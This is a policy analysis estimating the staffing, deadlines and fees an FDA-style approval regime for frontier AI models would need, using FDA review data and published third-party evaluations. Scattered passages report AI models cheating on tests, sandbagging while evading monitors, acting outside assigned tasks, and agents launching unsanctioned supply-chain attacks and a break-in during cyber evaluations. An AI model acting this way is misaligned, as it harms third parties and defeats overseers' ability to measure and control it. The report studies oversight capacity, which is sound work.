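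Congress must pass a new law for the FDA to keep collecting user fees after September 2027. The FDA published its proposed commitments for the next five years in August 2026. Under the proposal, it would give quarterly public updates on hiring, publish staff data for CDER and CBER, and report on its progress in restaffing the drug program, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026). The think tank warned that recent turnover could prevent the FDA from meeting its other commitments, which depend on experienced reviewers, statisticians and inspectors.

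The current agreement already includes hiring targets, and FDA has fallen further behind them each year. The table combines figures from the agency's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*.

| Fiscal year of target | Promised hires | Hired by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 210 | 201 |
| 2024 | 79 | 64 |
| 2025 | 44 | 17 |
| 2026 (first quarter only) | 15 | 0 |

The FDA made 282 of the 333 hires it promised for the first three years, or 85 percent. Yet in fiscal year 2025, CDER and CBER lost 1,317 more people than they hired. The hiring targets cover only the positions added under the agreement, and the FDA can fill those with existing employees. A target for total staff, or for experienced reviewers in each specialty, would have revealed the shortage much sooner.

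The proposal would also make it easier to tell whether shortages affect reviews. Starting in fiscal year 2028, outside assessors would examine first-cycle reviews of NMEs and BLAs under the current and next programs, according to Arnold & Porter. The assessors would look at the reasons for approvals and rejections, deadline extensions, and the timing and completeness of the FDA's messages to companies. Because the current program began in October 2022, they could compare reviews from before and after the 2025 losses.

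The same proposal would let the FDA extend a goal date by three months to resolve problems that inspectors find at a factory. That could spare some drugs a second review, but it would make on-time rates harder to compare with earlier years, because a review that would once have missed its deadline could count as on time.

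## How much expert labor goes into assessing a frontier model now

The clearest figures on the labor of assessing AI describe single exercises. One employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Six people from Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, are to spend four months inside OpenAI. If they work full time, that will come to about 4,160 hours, a little over half of what FDA staff spend on an average NME or BLA. But they will look for one kind of danger in whatever models OpenAI is training and using, whereas FDA reviewers examine every aspect of one drug. Estimating the labor needed for a complete review of one model means adding up exercises like these.

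### The evaluators and how many models they assess

The UK government (2025) describes the testing team at its AI Security Institute (AISI) as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into more than 30 frontier systems, or about 15 a year. In May 2024, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. Thirty researchers covering 15 systems a year works out to two staff years, or about 520 person-days, per system.

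That ratio is very rough. It divides an early staff count by a later count of models, so if the team has grown since, the true ratio is higher. But AISI's researchers also study persuasion and fraud, write free software for other evaluators and support outside research, so they spend much of their time on work that isn't tied to a particular model. Dividing the FDA's whole drug program by its new applications has the same flaw. AISI also didn't assess all 30 systems in the same way. In 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that covered only cyber capabilities.

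By its own count, CAISI had completed 40 pre-release evaluations by May 2026. It published an early one, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with AISI in November 2024. If the evaluations began around then, CAISI completed roughly 27 a year. Person-days per model can't be calculated from this total, because one model can go through several evaluations and the number of people who worked on each isn't included.

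METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its reports on individual models. METR published nine in 2025, six of them in partnership with the developers, but only two in the first nine months of 2026. The list omits some of METR's testing, such as its work on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but the drop is consistent with a shift in METR's work, since it spent part of 2026 assessing whole companies.

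The first of these larger exercises covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, and each company gave access to its most capable internal models. Each METR employee who worked every weekday of that period supplied 21 person-days, or about five per company.

Unlike these evaluators, the EU AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows this when the Office doubts that the developer is complying or needs to investigate a systemic risk. These evaluations aren't routine before each release, so they don't provide a figure for days per model either.

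### Building a test, running it and judging the result

AISI's latest test of OpenAI's models shows how unevenly the work is divided. The test is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to break into. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but the new one, Zero Energy, is better defended and has no planted route in.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the testing as an attempt to learn whether models can find an attack path on their own.

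According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI took five months to design, build and secure the cyber range. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. One person would work about 870 hours in five months, and a team of five would work about 4,300.

Running the test was quick and cheap by comparison.

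| Model | Completed runs | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

If every run had cost the median for its model, the 23 runs together would have cost about $6,700. At the FDA's full cost of $354,000 per FTE, one person working for five months costs about $148,000, 22 times as much. An hour of staff time at that rate costs $170, slightly more than the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra.

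AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release. The twelve runs took about 15 hours each, too long to fit into four days one after another, so some must have overlapped. An evaluator can shorten this stage without hiring anyone by doing more runs at once.

The costs in the table cover use of the models but not the people who keep a test under control. During what AISI calls a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on), and it had to make its testing environment more secure. An outside body that tests dangerous capabilities needs engineers for this work even when each run is cheap.

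Someone then has to interpret the results. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. AISI published its findings on December 1, 12 working days after the last run of GPT-6.2 Astra. If an expert had spent one day reading the record of each of the 23 runs, that work would have cost about $31,000 at the FDA's rate, nearly five times as much as the runs themselves.

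Some of that reading is unavoidable because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score can mean that a model found a loophole in the test. When METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on its standard set of software tasks, the measurement also depended heavily on what cheating its staff detected and how they treated it.

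Evaluators also have to replace tests that models learn to solve. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Two models then solved Zero Energy, one of the harder ranges that followed, the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, had expected it to stay unsolved for much longer. The range can still separate strong models from weaker ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. But it can't show much about what else a model that solves it could do, so someone will have to build a harder one.

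Four days of runs fit easily into the 30 days that the June executive order allows, and a few weeks of analysis might too, but five months of building the test do not. The evaluator must therefore have the test ready before the model arrives.

### What outsiders tested in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. The cards for two models from the second half of 2026 show how developers and outsiders divide the work of assessment.

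OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* came out on September 3, 2026. AISI and Apollo Research tested the model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI found the model sometimes acted outside its assigned task, even when the task's limits were explicit. These actions included simulated supply-chain attacks. Apollo found that the model falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

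AISI published an account of the supply-chain tests on September 28 and its Zero Energy results in December, almost three months after the system card. The information public at launch therefore did not include the hardest cyber test.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how one of them related to the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An outside reviewer would need to ask about details like when a test was built, since a model may pass a test only because its training included something similar. Asking takes time and knowledge of how the developer trains its models, but no new test runs.

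Judging models may also be getting harder. Futurum Group notes that GPT-6 Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than its predecessor, which leaves monitors less text to examine. The model can also underperform on purpose while evading monitors built to detect this.

METR tested the risk that Claude Fable 5.1 could speed up AI research. Anthropic rated that risk as low, and says in the system card that METR's findings were consistent with its assessment. Anthropic also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. To check that conclusion, a reviewer would need to know what those experts do as well as how to test a model.

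The card is more than 200 pages long. At ten pages an hour, one person would need half a working week just to read it, and a team with several specialties would need several times as many hours in total.

Developers' own testing hours are mostly unpublished. A system card may list the tests, but not how much labor they took. In the card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports five cyber evaluations alongside AISI's cyber range tests. Those five could have taken a few days with existing tools or many months if new ones had to be built. The FDA's hours likewise exclude the years a drug company spends on its trials, so in both fields the outside reviewers' hours are only a small part of the labor behind the evidence.

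### Assessors who work inside the companies

Outsiders have usually tested a model through an API, which lets them send it requests from their own computers. Often they tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and how it responds to warnings, neither of which can be learned by testing the final model. Apollo points out that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

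Since October 2026, two companies have let assessors work on their premises. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consultancy Accenture.

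A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will consider whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

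Transluce has a narrower task. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests and how well those tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is among the closest to an FDA review of the work described here.

The table converts the labor in these arrangements and in two earlier METR exercises into person-days. The conversion assumes full-time work and 260 working days a year, the same basis as an FTE.

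| Exercise | People | Length | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
| METR's assessment of four companies | – | 1 month | 21 per person |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | 6 weeks | 30 per person |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | 520 |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Continuing | 1,560 per year |

None of these figures is for a single model. The METR team at Anthropic would supply six FTEs a year, compared with 3.8 for an average NME or BLA, but Anthropic releases several models a year and uses others internally. People with employee-like access might also work part time, so 1,560 days is the most that six people would normally supply.

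Small exercises can still find flaws. The METR employee who spent three weeks examining only some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities. Those 15 person-days are less than 2 percent of the average labor for an NME or BLA review. But finding one serious flaw takes far less work than showing that a system has none, and a decision to approve a model would depend on something closer to showing the absence of serious flaws.

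Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Hiring more staff would address only Gyges's first objection. A voluntary assessor of any size lacks the legal authority that FDA reviewers have.

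Critics of OpenAI's program objected instead to its limits on access. Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but also concluded that the pilot fell short of the pledge. He thought it might satisfy the weaker promise that OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House.

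### What the assessors may publish

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The newer arrangements give assessors more freedom. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

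METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

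METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning the way Mulinari and Davis could when they downloaded the FDA's reviews of Relenza. A second team that wanted to verify METR's conclusion would need the same access and have to repeat much of the work.

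Earlier exercises were less restricted in this respect. In the four-company assessment, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

### How evaluators' access, computing power and pay compare

Developers control what outsiders can examine. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades companies' safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI's staff can also compare versions throughout training, change how they train the model and test it again.

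Reviewers of written evidence need access to documents and to answers from the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. FDA reviewers similarly send a company questions during a review, but the company has to satisfy them to get its drug approved.

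Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI could not verify the safeguards in the final configuration of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's April 2026 model. OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but outsiders had to take its word for this. If AISI could not verify the safeguards because it lacked a working copy of the final version, more testers would not have helped.

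METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that the models would have scored higher with more testing effort.

Scores also rise with computing power. AISI has shown that the amount an agent can use affects how capable it appears and how difficult a task it can solve. An evaluator with little computing power may therefore underestimate a model that criminals or governments could run for much longer. METR gets some of what it needs for its assessments, including access and model usage, from the companies it assesses, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

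METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, so it has to fund salaries from other sources. Laboratories can offer staff shares as well as salaries, but Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. This protects evaluators' independence, but a specialist who leaves a laboratory to assess it may have to give up a valuable part of their pay. Some senior people have moved into public testing anyway. By February 2024, in its first months, AISI had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

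## Estimating the staff a review of each AI model would need

No evaluator has published the hours it spends on a complete review of one frontier model, so a staffing estimate has to rely on hours recorded in another field. The FDA's records are unusually detailed, but its averages are only a starting point, because models differ from drugs in ways that change the work of review and developers replace models within months.

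### The calculation

The estimate takes five steps:

1. Sort the releases expected in a year into types, such as major new models and updates.
2. Assign each type a number of review hours.
3. Multiply the hours by the number of releases of that type, and add up the results.
4. Divide the total by 2,080, the hours in one FTE.
5. Multiply by a factor for supporting work, such as management, training and writing guidance.

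As a formula:

staff = M × Σ(n × h) / 2,080

*n* is the yearly number of releases of one type, *h* is the hours each review of that type takes, Σ sums over all types, and *M* is the multiplier for supporting work. The FDA forecasts its own needs in a similar way.

Suppose developers release 20 major models and 40 updates a year. Suppose also that a major model takes as long to review as an average NME or BLA, and an update as long as an average non-NME application. With the FDA's latest averages, the total is:

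(20 × 7,849) + (40 × 2,922) = 273,860 hours

That is 132 FTEs of direct review. The table shows how the multiplier changes the answer.

| Multiplier | What the total includes | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time spent on the reviews themselves | 132 |
| 2.9 | Reviews and a share of overhead, based on the FDA's cost per review | About 380 |
| 14.2 | All the duties of the FDA's drug program, from advice on trials to safety monitoring | About 1,870 |

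The multiplier of 2.9 is the 10.8 FTEs that the cost of an average review would fund, divided by the 3.7 FTEs of work that staff record for it. The multiplier of 14.2 is the drug program's 5,001 FTEs divided by the 352 spent reviewing original applications. At the FDA's full cost of $354,000 per FTE, 380 FTEs would cost about $135 million a year.

An estimate should correct for time lost to leave, training and administration only once. It can use the multiplier of 2.9, which already covers that time, or assume that each employee has 1,560 hours a year left for reviews, in which case 273,860 hours would need about 176 people. The multiplier of 14.2 includes the FDA's work on thousands of supplements, which resemble many AI updates, so anyone using it should probably leave minor updates out of the release count to avoid counting that work twice.

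The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify each new aircraft design before a manufacturer can sell it, offers a rough comparison for the size of a whole agency. Its certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, according to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal, based mainly on the FAA's process, for approving frontier models.

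### How many models developers release

The 20 major models and 40 updates are made-up numbers, but a total of 60 is plausible. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, a rate of about 30 a year. The company was slower a few months earlier. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that it released smaller, cheaper models at a rate of about 14 a year, while the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June date.

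Anthropic introduced at least eight models between April 7 and November 9, or about one a month, counting each matching pair of Fable and Mythos models as one. OpenAI introduced at least four between April and November, or about five a year. At these rates, the three companies would together release 31 to 47 models a year. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would add more.

Sorting the releases into major models and updates is harder, because version numbers are a poor guide to capability. Claude Sonnet 5 has a new whole number, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it says that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. Fable 5.1 changed only the decimal, yet Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. A regulator that sorted by version number would give Sonnet 5 the full review and Fable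 5.1 the short one.

Even counting releases takes some judgment. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was a family of five models, three released on one day in November 2025 and two a week later. Reviewing them as one major model and four updates would take about 19,500 hours at the FDA's averages, half the time five full reviews would take.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, rather than by product name. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold each year. They assumed that 40 percent of that computing power would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and divided this share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

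Their median forecast for 2026 was 15 new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 29. The table uses these figures for the number of major models and keeps the assumption of 40 updates.

| Major models per year | Direct review FTEs | FTEs with overhead (× 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (low end of forecast) | 79 | About 230 |
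| 15 (median forecast) | 113 | About 330 |
| 20 (example above) | 132 | About 380 |
| 29 (high end of forecast) | 166 | About 480 |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023. The actual counts all fell within its 90 percent ranges, but three of the four were above the median forecast. In 2021, developers released 19 such models, and the median forecast was 9. The forecast also leaves out modified versions of existing models, so it can't replace the assumed 40 updates. But it includes models available only outside the United States, which an American regulator might not review.

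How fast the workload grows also depends on which models require review. If a law covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the median forecasts imply about 17 new models in 2026 and 34 in 2028, which would take 64 and 128 FTEs to review. If the threshold instead rose with the largest training run, the number of new models would stay at about 15 a year, which would take 57 FTEs.

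*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that ever-larger initial training runs are no longer the main source of better capabilities. If so, any count of models based on a compute threshold could miss a dangerous one that took less compute to train, and a regulator would have to test capability early to decide which releases need a full review.

### How deadlines change the size of the team

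The number of people who must work at the same time depends on the deadline. The table shows how many full-time staff would be needed to review one major model, assuming the review takes 7,849 hours of work.

| Time allowed | People needed |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 |
| 8 months | 6 |
| 3 months | 15 |
| 1 month (21 working days) | 47 |
| 2 weeks | 98 |

The larger teams are feasible only if reviewers can divide the work, which itself adds work. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, takes about 20 hours to read. If each of four reviewers read it all, that would take 80 hours, or 1 percent of the total hours. For ninety-eight reviewers, it would take 1,960 hours, a quarter of the total, before they checked anything. They could split the reading by subject, but someone would still have to connect, say, a finding about how the model evades monitoring with one about its cyber skills.

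Releases also come in clusters. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon as the three most capable models, and all three had come out within about ten days. Fully reviewing all three in the same month would take 141 people, more than the 132 FTEs needed for all 60 of the year's reviews if they were evenly spaced. Neon scored only one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' main index, and treating it as an update would reduce the number of people needed to about 111.

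The FDA can handle such clusters because its reviews last for months. An AI regulator with the same deadlines would often finish a review after the model was out of date. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on June 30 and lists Sonnet 5.5 as a September release (Anthropic, 2026). A standard twelve-month review of Fable 5 that started in June 2026 would have ended in June 2027, long after Fable 5.1 and 5.2 had replaced the model.

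Starting the review before the model is finished would ease the conflict. With access three months before release, about 15 people could do the work that would take 47 people one month. But the developer may still be changing the model, so reviewers would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### How models differ from drugs

The estimate of 7,849 hours is based on reviewers mostly checking evidence that the company has produced. A regulator that had to produce the evidence itself would need more time. A team of five would work about 4,300 hours in the five months that AISI took to build its Zero Energy cyber range. Building such a test would add about 215 hours to each review if the regulator could use it on 20 major models, or more than 1,400 hours if the test became too easy for new models after three reviews. A developer that ran adequate tests and handed over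 the full records would save the regulator most of this work, although the regulator would still have to look for errors and omissions.

Drug reviewers usually know what result would count as success, because the company and the FDA discuss the main outcome before the trial. AI reviewers have no comparable standard. In July 2026 the Cato Institute complained that no one knew what had made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. By contrast, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001 per commercial rocket launch, according to Salvador.

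Without such a standard, reviewers must spend time deciding what to measure, how much risk is acceptable, and under what conditions to run each test. On one test of visual reasoning, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4 percent at its "high" effort setting and 28.0 percent at the higher "xhigh" setting, so reviewers can't assume that the highest setting will show a model's full ability. The lack of a standard can also shorten a review, because officials can stop whenever the deadline arrives if nobody has defined what the review must establish.

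Models that share components take less work to review. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one set of capability tests could serve both, and only the safeguards would need separate reviews. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed, and concludes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. At the FDA, a non-NME application takes on average 37 percent as many hours as an NME or BLA. If AI model reviews took as long as these, giving an update the short review instead of the full one would save about 4,900 hours, or 2.4 FTEs.

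The shortcut can fail in two ways. First, a less capable model can still behave worse than the one before it. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Second, a comparison repeats any mistake in the earlier assessment. Anthropic rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low but raised the rating to low for Fable 5.1, because incidents in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain. After such a change, a regulator would have to reconsider every approval that relied on the earlier rating.

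Changes after release also add work. An approved drug's active ingredient stays the same, but developers can change a model's safeguards at any time. When Fable returned to the market in July, it had new guardrails and switched to weaker models more often.

If developers made ten such changes a year to each of 20 major models, and each took as long to review as an average manufacturing supplement (74 hours), the regulator would need about 7 more FTEs. If each took as long as an average supplement about effectiveness (773 hours), it would need 74 more. Other companies also modify models or build them into their own products, and the regulator would have to decide whether those versions need review.

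Because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, its review may have to cover more subjects than a drug's. If each added danger took as long to assess as the FDA takes, on average, to review a supplement about effectiveness, five more would add nearly 3,900 hours, increasing the review's total hours by about half. Salvador points out that a model would also need different requirements depending on whether its developer uses it only internally, sells access to it or publishes it for anyone to download.

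But an AI review might not have to cover as much as a drug review. If the law required evidence only about safety, reviewers would not have to check the model's claimed benefits. A review limited to cyber capabilities, like the one under the June executive order, would be smaller still.

FDA staff have usually followed a drug through its trials by the time it is nearly ready for sale. An AI regulator might first see a model at that stage, and its staff would need extra hours to gain similar knowledge of it.

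Several proposals would involve the regulator earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first require companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, and might later require them to submit a risk assessment covering the capabilities they expect and their plans for security and testing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favors requiring developers to make the safety case for a model's release before they begin developing it. Under Salvador's plan, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements and tests during training.

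Early agreement should shorten the final review and prevent some disputes about the results. But it would probably increase the total hours, because the regulator would also spend time on models that developers later abandon.

### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Some critics doubt that an approval system would suit AI, regardless of its staffing. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who led the studies of FDA deadlines, examined the question with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Salvador, who favors an approval system, quotes and responds to several of their arguments.

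Carpenter and Ezell warned that the number of firms to regulate could be "so large as to defy manageability". Salvador replied that few companies could afford to train a frontier model, which would cost perhaps $1 billion by 2027. A compute threshold would exempt everyone else from review, so the regulator would have few applications at any one time.

The leading companies are few, but each releases models often. At recent rates, three developers together make 31 to 47 releases a year, so the review workload may not be small.

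The threshold would also become less useful over time, as Salvador acknowledges. In 2024 it cost more than $150 million to train a model with the capabilities implied by 10^26 operations. Salvador cites a forecast that the cost would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. A regulator could raise the threshold to limit its workload, but would then miss cheaper models with dangerous capabilities.

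Salvador suggests giving models different levels of scrutiny, from simple reporting to full certification. The lowest level need not take much labor. Spending 74 hours on each of 100 lesser models would take 3.6 FTEs. The difficulty is deciding which models can safely get so little attention.

Carpenter and Ezell also object that approval works best with "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI lacks. The FDA can use data from thousands of patients and many earlier drugs to estimate how often a new drug will cause heart problems. Salvador suggests a regulator could instead require developers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Secure testing environments might also produce a lot of data on how models behave.

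Large samples are now cheap for some risks. AISI's median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so a thousand runs would cost about $168,000, or half the cost of one FTE. But a thousand attacks on one simulated network would measure how well the model attacks that network and provide little evidence of how often criminals would use it to attack real hospitals. More data of this kind can't define the risk, so that part of the objection is still valid.

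Salvador uses the term "Lucretius problem" for regulators setting standards as if future harms could not be much worse than past ones, or very different from them. The FDA's rules grew out of past disasters, but AI has a much shorter history of accidents to learn from. A review that only worked through a list of known dangers could be quick and still miss the most important one, so the staffing estimate should include hours for an open-ended search for others. Salvador considers listing every requirement for safe release one of the hardest problems in approval, and calls for much more research on it.

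One point Carpenter and Ezell make in favor of approval is that drug companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge their next application, because they earn more from new products than from old ones. Salvador expects the same of AI developers, because rivals overtake each model within about a year. The AI Now Institute considers fines a weaker incentive, because rich technology firms budget for them.

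Developers now replace their models within months, which strengthens this incentive and makes every week of delay more expensive for them. Reviewers would therefore face more pressure to finish. Developers could also cheat even if they had good relations with the regulator. Salvador warns that a developer could report false results or release a different model from the one the regulator approved. Checking for this would take extra work, much as the FDA's inspections do.

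Salvador also suggests passing much of the work to applicants, for example by having trusted developers run automated evaluations, so that only senior decision-makers would need rare expertise. This would save a lot of labor compared with a regulator running every test itself, but it would cut much less from the 7,849 hours, because that figure is already based on the company producing the evidence.

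### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the example of 20 major models and 40 updates. The totals cover only direct review, except in the first row.

| Assumption changed | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier: 1 or 14.2 | 132 FTEs | 1,870 FTEs |
| Hours per major model: 1,700 or 20,249 | 29 FTEs | 340 FTEs |
| Type of release: all 60 are updates or all are major | 84 FTEs | 226 FTEs |
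| Number of major models: 6 or 29 | 79 FTEs | 166 FTEs |

The low figure for hours is the time ten people could work in the 30 days that the June order allows. The high figure is the 7,849 hours of an average review plus the 12,400 hours that FDA staff spend on drugs in trials for each original application. In both cases, an update still takes 37 percent as many hours as a major model.

The multiplier affects the estimate most, changing it by a factor of 14, but much of that range reflects uncertainty about the regulator's duties. The multiplier would be closer to 2.9 for a body that only reviewed models before release, and higher for one that also advised developers during training, monitored models after release and wrote national standards. Lawmakers could narrow the range considerably by deciding what the regulator should do.

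Once they have done so, the hours per review matter most. Doubling the hours for both types of release doubles the staff, whereas doubling only the number of major models raises the staff by 57 percent. The hours are also the hardest input to find, because evaluators must record their time by model and type of work. Anyone can count releases from public announcements.

A regulator that reviewed 60 models a year could have useful averages within a year or two if its staff recorded the hours they spent on each review from the start. Existing evaluators could provide a first figure sooner by publishing the hours they spent on one complete assessment.

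## Ways to supply the reviewers: fees, outside evaluators and automation

In the previous section's example, reviewing 20 major AI models and 40 updates a year took about 380 FTEs including overhead, or $135 million at the FDA's costs. Raising the money looks like the easiest part of supplying these reviewers. Congress could charge developers for the work, as it charges drug companies. It would also have to decide whether the reviewers should work for the government or for private organizations. Software could do part of the job.

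### How the FDA's fees work

Drug companies pay the FDA a fee when they submit an application and an annual "program fee" for each eligible product on the market. For fiscal year 2027, the application fee is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to RAPS. The program fee is $416,857 per product. The FDA sets the rates so that program fees bring in 80 percent of the revenue and application fees 20 percent.

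The annual fees keep income steady when fewer applications arrive than expected. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that application fees for fiscal year 2024 brought in $214 million, a quarter less than planned. Annual fees were 6 percent above plan, so the total was within 0.2 percent of the target.

In fiscal year 2025 the FDA waived or excepted 43 percent of application fees, mostly for drugs that treat rare diseases. A small business can also get a waiver for its first application.

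Fees paid for 77 percent of the $1.76 billion the program spent in fiscal year 2025, and taxpayers covered the rest. To collect and spend fees, the FDA must also spend a minimum amount of ordinary public funding on drug review. That year the minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million in public funding. The FDA also keeps a reserve of unspent fees so that reviewers can keep working if Congress fails to pass a budget on time.

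Fee income doesn't guarantee enough reviewers. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* provides for 352 new employees between 2023 and 2027 to carry out the current program's new commitments. Fees also paid for four more reviewer posts at CDER to handle a growing workload, but the center had filled only one by September 2025. The program's unspent fees rose from $297 million to $414 million that year, partly because the FDA spent less on contracts and other operating costs.

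### What similar fees would raise from AI developers

The table applies the FDA's 2027 rates to the example of 60 releases. It charges half the full fee for updates and assumes every model stays on sale for a year.

| Fee | Number | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full application fee for major models | 20 | $92 million |
| Half application fee for updates | 40 | $92 million |
| Annual fee for each model on sale | 60 | $25 million |
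| Total | | $209 million |

This would more than cover the $135 million, but 88 percent of the revenue would come from application fees. If developers released only six major models in a year, the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast, revenue would fall by a third.

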